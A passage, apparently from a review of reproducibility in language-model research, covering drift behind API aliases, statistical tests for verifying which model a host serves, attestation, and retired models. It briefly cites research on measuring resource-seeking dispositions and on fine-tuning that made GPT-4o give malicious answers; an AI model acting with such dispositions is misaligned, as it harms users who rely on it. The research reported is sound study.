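A change in the model, or in the software around it, is by far the most likely explanation for the reversal, because GPT-4o scored about the same on both tests. But the audit was small and compared new conversations with a set somebody else had produced, so a change in the simulated user or the grading could in principle have been the cause.

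Kirgis and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that behaviour changed even though the version remained the same. OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT is using, so customers should expect the model behind it to change. The audit shows how much behaviour can change behind an alias, but it does not show that a dated snapshot changed. Researchers could not have used the alias to repeat the August test in October.

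Scores also differed by interface. GPT-4o averaged 12.70 points per turn for harmful behaviours through the API and 7.40 in the chat window, even though OpenAI offered these API names so that developers could test the models used in ChatGPT. The company may use different instructions, filters or fine-tuning in the two places. A study of how a chatbot affects its users therefore has to test the chat product, although this is slow. Research assistants in this study copied every message by hand.

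### Null tests and error bars

To show that a model has drifted, a researcher has to show that the change is larger than the model's ordinary variation. The simplest way to measure that variation is a null test, which involves running the same version twice under the same conditions and measuring how much the results differ.

Chen and colleagues compared the effect of randomness with the effect of changing versions for one task. They gave GPT-3.5 1,506 opinion questions from public surveys, and 27% of the answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Randomness therefore explains at most about a quarter of the difference between the versions.

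Counting changed answers reveals drift that average accuracy can hide. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made about as many new ones. In a labelling study, a shift in errors like this could change the conclusion even if accuracy stayed the same.

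Error bars show how far a result could be off because the test has a limited number of questions. For two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 50 programming problems, GPT-4's fall from 52% to 10% is 42 points, give or take 16, so it is clearly real. Its rise from 52% to 70% after the formatting marks were removed is 18 points, give or take 19, and could be chance. Both versions were given the same 50 problems, so comparing them problem by problem would probably give a narrower interval.

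The most careful study of these questions so far is Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), wanted to detect changes in traits such as a model's willingness to expand its own resources or comply with harmful requests. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful.

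Each version answered every question twice. On a set of 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With 95% intervals, about 1 in 20 comparisons should show a change where there is none, and 2 of 40 did, which matches the expected rate.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, this was about 3 points on the self-interest questions. For Llama it was 8 to 11 points, because its answers varied more. The same rule applies roughly to an ordinary accuracy test. If a model is right about half the time and the researcher compares only the total scores from two runs, a test with 100 questions can reliably detect a change of about 20 points, and one with 1,000 questions a change of about 6. Detecting a change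 half as large takes four times as many questions.

A study that finds no significant change should therefore report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For example, if the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the bound is 3 points in either direction. "No drift larger than 3 points" is much more useful than "no significant drift", because a test with only ten questions could find no significant drift in almost any model.

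Readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so API users who make two runs one after the other may understate the ordinary variation. Spreading the repeated runs over several hours or days is safer, although a provider could update an alias in the meantime. Results can also depend on whether reasoning is on. When three quarters of the medical training data were harmful, Qwen's drift on the self-interest questions was 1 point with reasoning on, too small to detect, and 30 points with reasoning off. A test that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed almost all of the drift.

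Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often providers' updates have such effects. But the method needs only a model's answers, so any API user can copy it by running a fixed set of questions several times at the start of a project and again at the end. Researchers can't add the initial runs later, because by then the alias may point to a different model.

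## How can an outsider check which model an API is serving?

An outsider can collect answers from the API and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. This usually detects when the API is serving a completely different model, but it can miss small alterations, and it can raise a false alarm when a host has only added its own instructions. Anyone can download a trusted copy of an open-weight model, but only the company has a trusted copy of a closed one.

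Hosts have a reason to alter the models they serve, because quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) reduces the memory a model needs, and switching to a smaller model saves even more. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to call themselves Llama, and the models generally complied. Models answered direct questions about size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time.

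### Testing whether two samples come from one distribution

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the trusted copy, called the reference, gives the answer y to the prompt x. Let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the API. The auditor wants to test this hypothesis:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every answer y

An API that returns only text doesn't reveal the probabilities of the model's possible answers, so an auditor has to test samples of its answers to judge whether they come from the expected model. A false alarm occurs when the test reports a difference although there is none, and researchers usually design the test so that this happens 5% of the time when the models are the same. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

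An outsider can't simply check for identical answers, because rounding errors and differences in software can change a model's output even at temperature zero. When Cai and colleagues compared several APIs with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two answers are by counting matching characters:

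k(y, y′) = number of positions at which y and y′ have the same character

For example, "cat" and "cot" score 2, while "cat" and "dog" score 0. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples. If y₁ and y₂ are reference answers and z₁ and z₂ are API answers to the same prompt, then:

MMD = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(z₁, z₂)] − 2 × E[k(y₁, z₁)]

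E stands for the average over random draws. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose an auditor prompts the reference model and the API three times each for a three-letter word. The reference model returns "cat", "cat" and "cot", and the API returns "dog", "dog" and "dot".

| Pairs compared | Matching characters | Average |
|---|---|---|
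| Reference with reference (3 pairs) | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| API with API (3 pairs) | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| Reference with API (9 pairs) | 0 four times, 1 four times, 2 once | 0.67 |

MMD = 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.67 = 3.33

To find out whether 3.33 could be due to chance, the auditor uses a permutation test. If the two sources are the same, it makes no difference which source each word came from. The auditor therefore recalculates the MMD for each of the ten ways to divide the six words into two groups of three. Only the original division gives a value as high as 3.33, and the next highest is 1.11. The p-value, the share of divisions with a value at least as high as the observed one, is 1/10. This is above 0.05, so six words are too few to reject the hypothesis that the sources are the same. With four words from each source there would be 35 possible divisions, and the p-value could be as low as 0.03.

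Real audits use many prompts and compare only answers to the same prompt. There are too many possible divisions to try, so a program shuffles the answers at random, perhaps 1,000 times.

Because the test looks at each position separately, it misses some differences. For example, one model might answer "ab" or "cd" with equal probability, and another "ad" or "cb" with equal probability. The models never give the same answer, but they have the same letter frequencies at each position, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because tests that can detect every difference need far more samples.

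### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per passage from each source. The median power was 77.4% over a range of altered models, including quantised ones and ones with a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). The median hides large differences between models. This is how often the test detected quantisation when the reference stored each weight in 32 bits:

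| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 89% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 12% | 6% |

The false alarm rate was 4% to 7%, so a detection rate of 6% or 8% is no better than chance. When one model completely replaced another, the test always detected it, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the detection rate was about 75%.

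In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a host's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity had not necessarily swapped the model, since a lower temperature could also explain why its answers were less varied than the reference's.

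Passing the test proves little about quantisation. Together AI, a host that Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantisation and still passed every test.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results. On smaller models with 8-bit weights, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test worked on models with 70 billion weights when every answer came from the quantised version. When only a fifth of the answers did, its power fell to about 5%, so a host could evade the test by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. They also warn that different serving software can make two genuine copies of a model look different. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

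### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for a host to recognise. It uses ordinary user questions and sends each one to the API only once. The auditor runs the reference locally and follows these steps:

1. Get one answer from the API and 100 from the reference for each question.
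2. Score every answer by how unusual its words are for the reference. The reference's most probable token at each position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. Find the position of the API's score among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 70 of them, the position is 0.70.
4. Test whether the positions for all the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

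The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For n positions sorted from lowest to highest, r₁ to rₙ, it is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four questions with positions 0.10, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85 give about 0.02, because the positions are spread almost evenly. Positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61, because the API keeps producing words that the reference would rarely produce.

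With 100 API calls per audit, the rank test did better than the MMD test at detecting 4-bit models, though the two were almost equal for Llama. The rank test's power for 4-bit Gemma, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, was 39%, compared with 21% for MMD. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

The rank test avoided one false alarm. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral in every trial because the API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

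### Honest hosts that differ

Hidden instructions cause more false alarms than missing spaces. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with each of three system prompts, which are instructions that a host can place before a user's message. The weights stayed the same, so any finding that the model had changed was a false alarm. The MMD test gave false alarms in 10 of 15 cases and the rank test in 8. For three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to cause a false alarm in the MMD test.

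Wang and colleagues propose checking a model's identity by testing which tools it chooses. Their program gives the model a task and several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and counts how often the model picks each one. With 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave a false alarm in 1 of the 15 cases with added instructions.

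A researcher may still want to know about those instructions because they can change a study's results, even though the host is honest about which model it serves. Such instructions are probably common. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44% deviated from the model's official input format.

TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted the MMD and rank tests to tolerate legitimate differences in temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that neither could then detect a host that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. The company's method first finds the temperature at which the API's answers, as a group, are typical of the reference model, then counts individual answers that are still very improbable under that model. Its false alarm rate was at most 7% on each of 26 honest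 endpoints. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but in one case it almost never detected the previous version of the same Qwen model, even when that version gave a quarter of the answers.

Hosts of the same open-weight model can also produce quite different test scores. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
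|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy on HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 248 | 2,988 |

Some of the gap in accuracy may be chance, but software alone can have effects of this size. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points between programs that ran the same weights. Few papers give readers the information to check whether software affected a result. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), only about 36% of papers that ran models locally and released no code named the program they used.

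A host may also serve the model faithfully most of the time and badly on occasion. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured average and extreme deviations on seven services hosting DeepSeek models. Neither was clearly related to accuracy on single science questions. On long programming tasks, services with large extreme deviations tended to do worse as the tasks required more work, perhaps because one bad stretch can ruin everything that follows. Seven services are too few to establish this.

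Wu and colleagues also stress that a host can pass a text test but still fail at calling tools or reading long documents. They recommend combining text tests with ability tests, such as the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks hosts of Moonshot AI's models.

### Fingerprints and token counts

The tests above check whether an API serves one particular model. Fingerprinting is meant to identify an unknown model from a list of candidates. The tool LLMmap uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper method based on one-token answers, such as the number a model tends to give when asked for a random one.

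Comparing token counts seems to take even less effort. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, and models that share a tokenizer should give the same counts, apart from a fixed number added by hidden instructions. If one API reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and another reports 15, 23 and 34, the difference is always 3, which suggests that they use the same tokenizer.

Bo Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether comparing token counts could show that two models belong to the same family. Each pair's score was the share of 30 texts for which the two models' counts differed by the most common amount. On 12 pairs of models, a threshold of 0.725 separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Chen then fixed the threshold and tried 12 new pairs, but only six could be scored because some APIs limited the number of requests or left out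 the counts. The method identified two of the four related pairs and rejected both unrelated ones.

Six pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but two clear misses show that related models don't always have matching counts. Bo Chen concludes that matching counts are evidence of shared tokenization and input formatting, not of shared weights. A dishonest host could also report false counts. Token counts are more useful for finding hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues found one endpoint that consistently counted 25 more tokens than the official format required.

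### Why closed models are harder to check

The rank test and API-TAIL need the reference model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. The MMD test and the tool-choice test use only the model's output, but they need a trusted source to compare it with.

When a reseller offers a closed model, an outsider can compare its answers with those from the company's official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested three of the resellers closely and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each reseller.

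Eleven of the 24 reseller endpoints also failed an identity check with LLMmap. Two services sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Some of the failures are probably false alarms. In four cases the fingerprint matched a more expensive model than the one on sale, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, which a reseller would have little reason to provide. In a trial with known models, the method raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, another reseller, matched OpenAI's own API.

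An outsider can test the official API itself only by comparing it with its own past outputs. Gao and colleagues designed their method to allow this, using earlier answers from the same API as the reference. A researcher could save 250 answers in March, collect another 250 in June and run the permutation test, which doesn't require any more answers from the March version. Such a test could have given statistical evidence of a change like the one behind gpt-5-chat-latest in 2025.

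A significant difference would show that the service had changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, quantisation or different instructions. If the company had already quantised the model before March, the test would find no difference. The test also can't establish that the March model was the one described in the company's publications. With an open-weight model, researchers can confirm this by downloading it.

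### Hardware attestation and other proofs

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by proving what they run. The most practical method is remote attestation, which uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't secretly alter. A provider would load the model and the code that runs it into this environment. The hardware would calculate a hash of these files, a short code that in practice changes if any part of them changes, and sign it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Users could check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.

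For an open-weight model, anyone could calculate the expected hash from the published files. Attestation could then show that a host used exactly those weights, including the right level of quantisation, which the statistical tests often can't do. For a closed model, outsiders have no published files from which to calculate the expected hash, but matching hashes from March and June would still prove that the weights hadn't changed.

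Attestation could also link a deployed model to an earlier safety test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that tests a model in a protected environment and publishes a signed record of the result and the model's hash. When the provider later loads a model to serve customers, the system stops if that model's hash doesn't match the published one.

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. A host could still add instructions to a prompt undetected if the code that adds them runs outside the protected environment. Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and someone has to check that the measured code does what it should.

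The slowdown from protection appears manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on one accelerator, with and without protection. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 15% when the model handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at a time. They didn't test a model that needs many accelerators.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. But Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) still describes the computational overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

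The main obstacle to attestation is that providers have to offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document attestation for their models, and that the model APIs of Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer it, although Google and Amazon both sell the underlying technology. If a regulator required attestation, providers could adapt that technology within two to three years.

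## What happens to published results when a model is retired?

When a model is retired, outsiders can no longer rerun the experiments behind published results that relied on it. They can still test the conclusions on another model, or recheck the retired model's answers if the researchers published them. But if another model gives a different result, it is hard to know whether the first study was wrong or the models differ. Open weights prevent this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy, but they don't help when researchers never published their code or data. In software engineering, the field with the best evidence, missing code or data has blocked more reruns than retirement has.

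### Codex

OpenAI had offered Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, free through its API since 2021 as a limited beta. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed users that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. Willison (2023), in *21st March 2023*, pointed out that people were using the model for much more than code, and thought three days' notice would shake their confidence in OpenAI.

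The email told everyone to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but some users couldn't do so without redesigning their work. In the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, one user had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fitted within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but exceeded GPT-3.5 Turbo's limit of 4,096.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to measure the damage to research in the AI Snake Oil article *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 computer science papers written since August 2021 on the preprint server arXiv with "Codex" in the abstract. They thought this was an undercount because it left out drafts and papers that had appeared elsewhere. It also left out papers that named Codex only in the main text, though some of the 96 may have mentioned the model without using it.

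Kapoor and Narayanan argued that reproducing a result requires the exact model, because a small change in a model can greatly affect what people build with it. Suppose a paper reports that Codex solved 60% of a set of programming tasks, and a second team gets 45% with GPT-3.5 Turbo (these figures are invented). The newer model may be worse at these tasks, or the first team may have counted wrong answers as right, and researchers could find out which only by running Codex again.

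OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick defended the decision by saying that the Codex beta had always been free, limited and separate from the company's widely available models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). This is a fair answer to a business that built a product on a beta, but it doesn't help the readers of a hundred papers that used Codex, who never agreed to the beta's terms.

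After the criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep Codex running for researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan weren't satisfied, because researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided who got access without explaining who counted as a researcher, and the access was only "for a limited period of time".

That period lasted about nine months. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of the largest Codex model on 2 June 2023, so the company was still serving it then. It shut the model down for good on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's current programme for researchers serves a different purpose. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000 for any publicly available model, which excludes the retired ones.

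### The end of GPT-3

OpenAI shut down GPT-3 itself on the same day as Codex, having announced the shutdown six months earlier, on 6 July 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a dated history of its shutdowns, lists the four original base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and later versions trained to follow instructions, such as text-davinci-003.

Customers also lost every model they had made by fine-tuning the originals. In the Codex thread, a user who was fine-tuning curie had asked what would happen if OpenAI ended that service too. OpenAI answered in August 2023 that the old fine-tuned models would stop working the following January and that customers would have to train new ones on a different base. Researchers who had kept their training examples could do this, but the new base would produce a different model even with the same examples.

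As replacements, OpenAI offered two new base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for them in October 2024 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 September 2026. By mid-November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI suggests replacing them with gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, but these are assistants, so they are poor substitutes in a study of how a base model continues text. OpenAI will also shut down gpt-5-mini on 11 December 2026, less than eleven weeks after the date scheduled for the two base models.

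These shutdowns have left some earlier comparisons only partly repeatable. Anyone can still download Flan-T5 and rerun Hu and Levy's grammar tests on it, but the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models they also tested are no longer available. Schick and Schütze couldn't try their prompts on GPT-3 in 2020, and no one outside OpenAI can try them now.

### The drift study

OpenAI has also retired the models in the best-known study of drift, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI gives these shutdown dates:

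| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 | 18 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 | 15 months |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | 3 years |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 3 years 4 months |

All four lasted much longer than critics expected. Other researchers had three years to repeat the GPT-4 comparison. In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that OpenAI kept snapshots for only three months, and had called the prospects for reproducible research with them dim to non-existent.

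When a provider retires an API-only model, researchers can no longer repeat earlier tests or run new ones to check the conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor could back up their objection to the prime-number test only because the four snapshots it used were still available. A critic who thought of the same objection today could reread the old answers but couldn't put new questions to those models. Similarly, an audit found that gpt-5-chat-latest behaved in opposite ways in August and October 2025, but OpenAI shut it down on 23 July 2026, so nobody can investigate further what had changed.

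### How much warning researchers get

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as its chat and deep research models, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model. Google Cloud set no minimum notice in its May 2026 policy and announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

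The notice that companies have actually given varies widely:

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

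OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three. The company appears to be breaking its own policy, since it gives no safety or compliance reason in its list and neither model resembles its examples of specialised variants. Researchers who use its models therefore can't count on six months. Three months is short by academic standards. If a paper spends four months in peer review, the model it used could be retired before a referee asks for another run.

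OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model after its shutdown date if they buy dedicated capacity through its sales team, but probably few research groups could afford this.

For each active model, Anthropic states the earliest date it might retire the model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. This is more useful for planning a study than a notice period, because researchers know the date when they choose the model. After that date, they can rely only on the 60 days' notice. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days.

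Google sometimes keeps a model's name working after replacing the model. On 8 October 2026, it declared Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated, eight weeks after its release, and announced that requests for it now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash that day. A program that calls gemini-3.7-flash still gets answers, but from a different model, whereas a call to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the researcher finds out at once. If a group was halfway through labelling its articles that day, its dataset may now contain labels from two models under one name. In December, Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon too, seven weeks after its general release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

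Google also closes some models to new users before existing users lose access. The researchers who produced a result can then keep using the model, but a team that has never used it can't start using it to check that result. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model one month before retiring it. In September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models in its Gemini API to customers who had actively used them before.

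Retirement dates also differ between platforms that serve the same model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user with a fine-tuned version of that model pointed out that one Google service listed no shutdown date and another listed 20 October 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run. Researchers who lose access to a model on one platform may still find it on another, though hosts can differ in ways that affect results.

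### Weights that a company keeps but doesn't serve

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. It lists the loss of research on past models as a drawback of retirement, along with the loss to users who value a particular model and possible risks to safety and model welfare. It still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number.

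Preserving a retired model's weights means that experiments on it could be rerun later. Anthropic could settle a dispute about an old result by repeating the experiment or letting an outside team do so, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until Anthropic gives them access, outside researchers can't use the preserved models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise for going beyond what other AI companies had done, but saw practical access to older models as the main thing still missing. OpenAI's retirement policy promises notice but doesn't mention preserving weights.

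Anthropic has made one exception so far, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat product and to API users who ask for it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally, but it does not promise to do the same for other models.

Because of this exception, a sceptic could still give Opus 3 (then called Claude 3 Opus) the German texts on which Bucher and Martini recorded its implausibly low score, and find out what went wrong. Researchers can no longer do the same for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results in that paper, because OpenAI scheduled the last versions of both models for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

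Preserving an experiment requires keeping its original settings available as well as the model's weights. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, for any model. Anyone repeating an Opus 3 study at temperature zero must therefore use an earlier version of the API, which is possible only while Anthropic supports it. With open weights, researchers can archive the model together with the code that runs it.

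### Attempts to rerun published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how well such research holds up. The team tried to rerun studies from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Of 85 papers reporting experiments with language models, 69 used OpenAI's. Only 18 of those 69 seemed, at first inspection, to come with complete code and data, and five of the 18 worked when the team tried to run them.

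They repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study, and calculated the range that contained 95% of the results. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell inside this range.

| What the study used the model for | Published figures inside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
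| Writing regular expressions (text search patterns) | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Analysing system logs | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

Some of the differences were large. The translation study had reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but in the reruns between 45.6% and 55.3% did. The study of code summaries had found that a new way of writing prompts beat a simpler one in Java, Python and PHP. The rerun changed that conclusion, because the new way was still slightly ahead in Java but did worse in Python and PHP.

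The successes are weaker than they look. In one set-up of the security study, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 reruns. A published figure would almost certainly fall within a range that wide, and Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about this result.

The failures don't show that the original studies were wrong either, because four of the five reruns may not have used the original model. Three of the papers didn't specify which version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 they had used, so the team had to guess. The regular expressions paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code didn't, and the team used a later one. Nobody can tell how much of the 30-point gap in the translation study is due to the model and how much to the study, which is the problem Kapoor and Narayanan described after the Codex shutdown.

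### Missing code and missing models

Retired models affected five of the 18 studies that had looked fit to rerun. Angermeir and colleagues found these problems, and several studies had more than one:

| Problem | Studies affected (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Faulty code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Program could not run | 2 |
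| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Retired external interface | 1 |

Two of the five studies that had used retired models still ran in part, because they had also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was the study of code summaries, which had mostly used code-davinci-002, the Codex model that OpenAI shut down in January 2024. The other three didn't run at all, but two also had faulty code. Retired services were the only listed problem in just one of the 13 studies that failed to run.

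Missing material was a much bigger obstacle in the full set of 85 papers. For 35 of them, the researchers had published no code or no data, and for another 15 the files were too incomplete to recover. Nobody could have rerun those 50 studies (59%) even if every model had remained available. Eight papers identified the model only by a description such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", a problem that open weights wouldn't have solved either.

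A larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), found similar weaknesses. It examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, along with their code and documentation, for signs that others would have trouble repeating the work. Only 13.3% of the papers had no such signs. The survey didn't rerun any experiments, so some of those papers might still fail, and some of the others might work after a small repair.

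The most common problems concerned access and licences (35.9% of papers), code (35.5%) and missing version information (32.2%). Of 477 links to code or data, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unusable material. The survey doesn't count retired models separately, and its categories are too broad to provide that count. The access category includes papers that relied on a closed API and papers whose own code lacked a clear licence. The version category includes unspecified GPT-4 snapshots and unspecified versions of ordinary software libraries, and a missing library version can undermine a study of an open-weight model just as easily.

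Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while missing version information rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the growth in version and access problems to the use of closed APIs. This is plausible, but the later papers come mostly from three leading conferences and the earlier ones from a wider range of sources, so part of the change may be due to this difference in sampling.

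Retirement will account for a growing share of failed reproductions as papers age. Researchers can repair old code or publish missing data years later, but they can't bring back a closed model that its provider has retired. Angermeir and colleagues did their work about a year after the conferences, when GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were still available. At least four of their five reruns used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 or gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. Their code is public and packaged to run on any machine, but nobody can repeat those reruns without the models.

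## What could researchers learn by fine-tuning closed models through an API?

Researchers could learn how a leading company's model behaves after training on data they chose, but not what the training changed inside it. The best-known result is that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered this through its API, while attempts to explain it relied on open-weight models and on OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and after January 2027 nobody will be able to repeat these experiments on its platform.

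### How a fine-tuning API works

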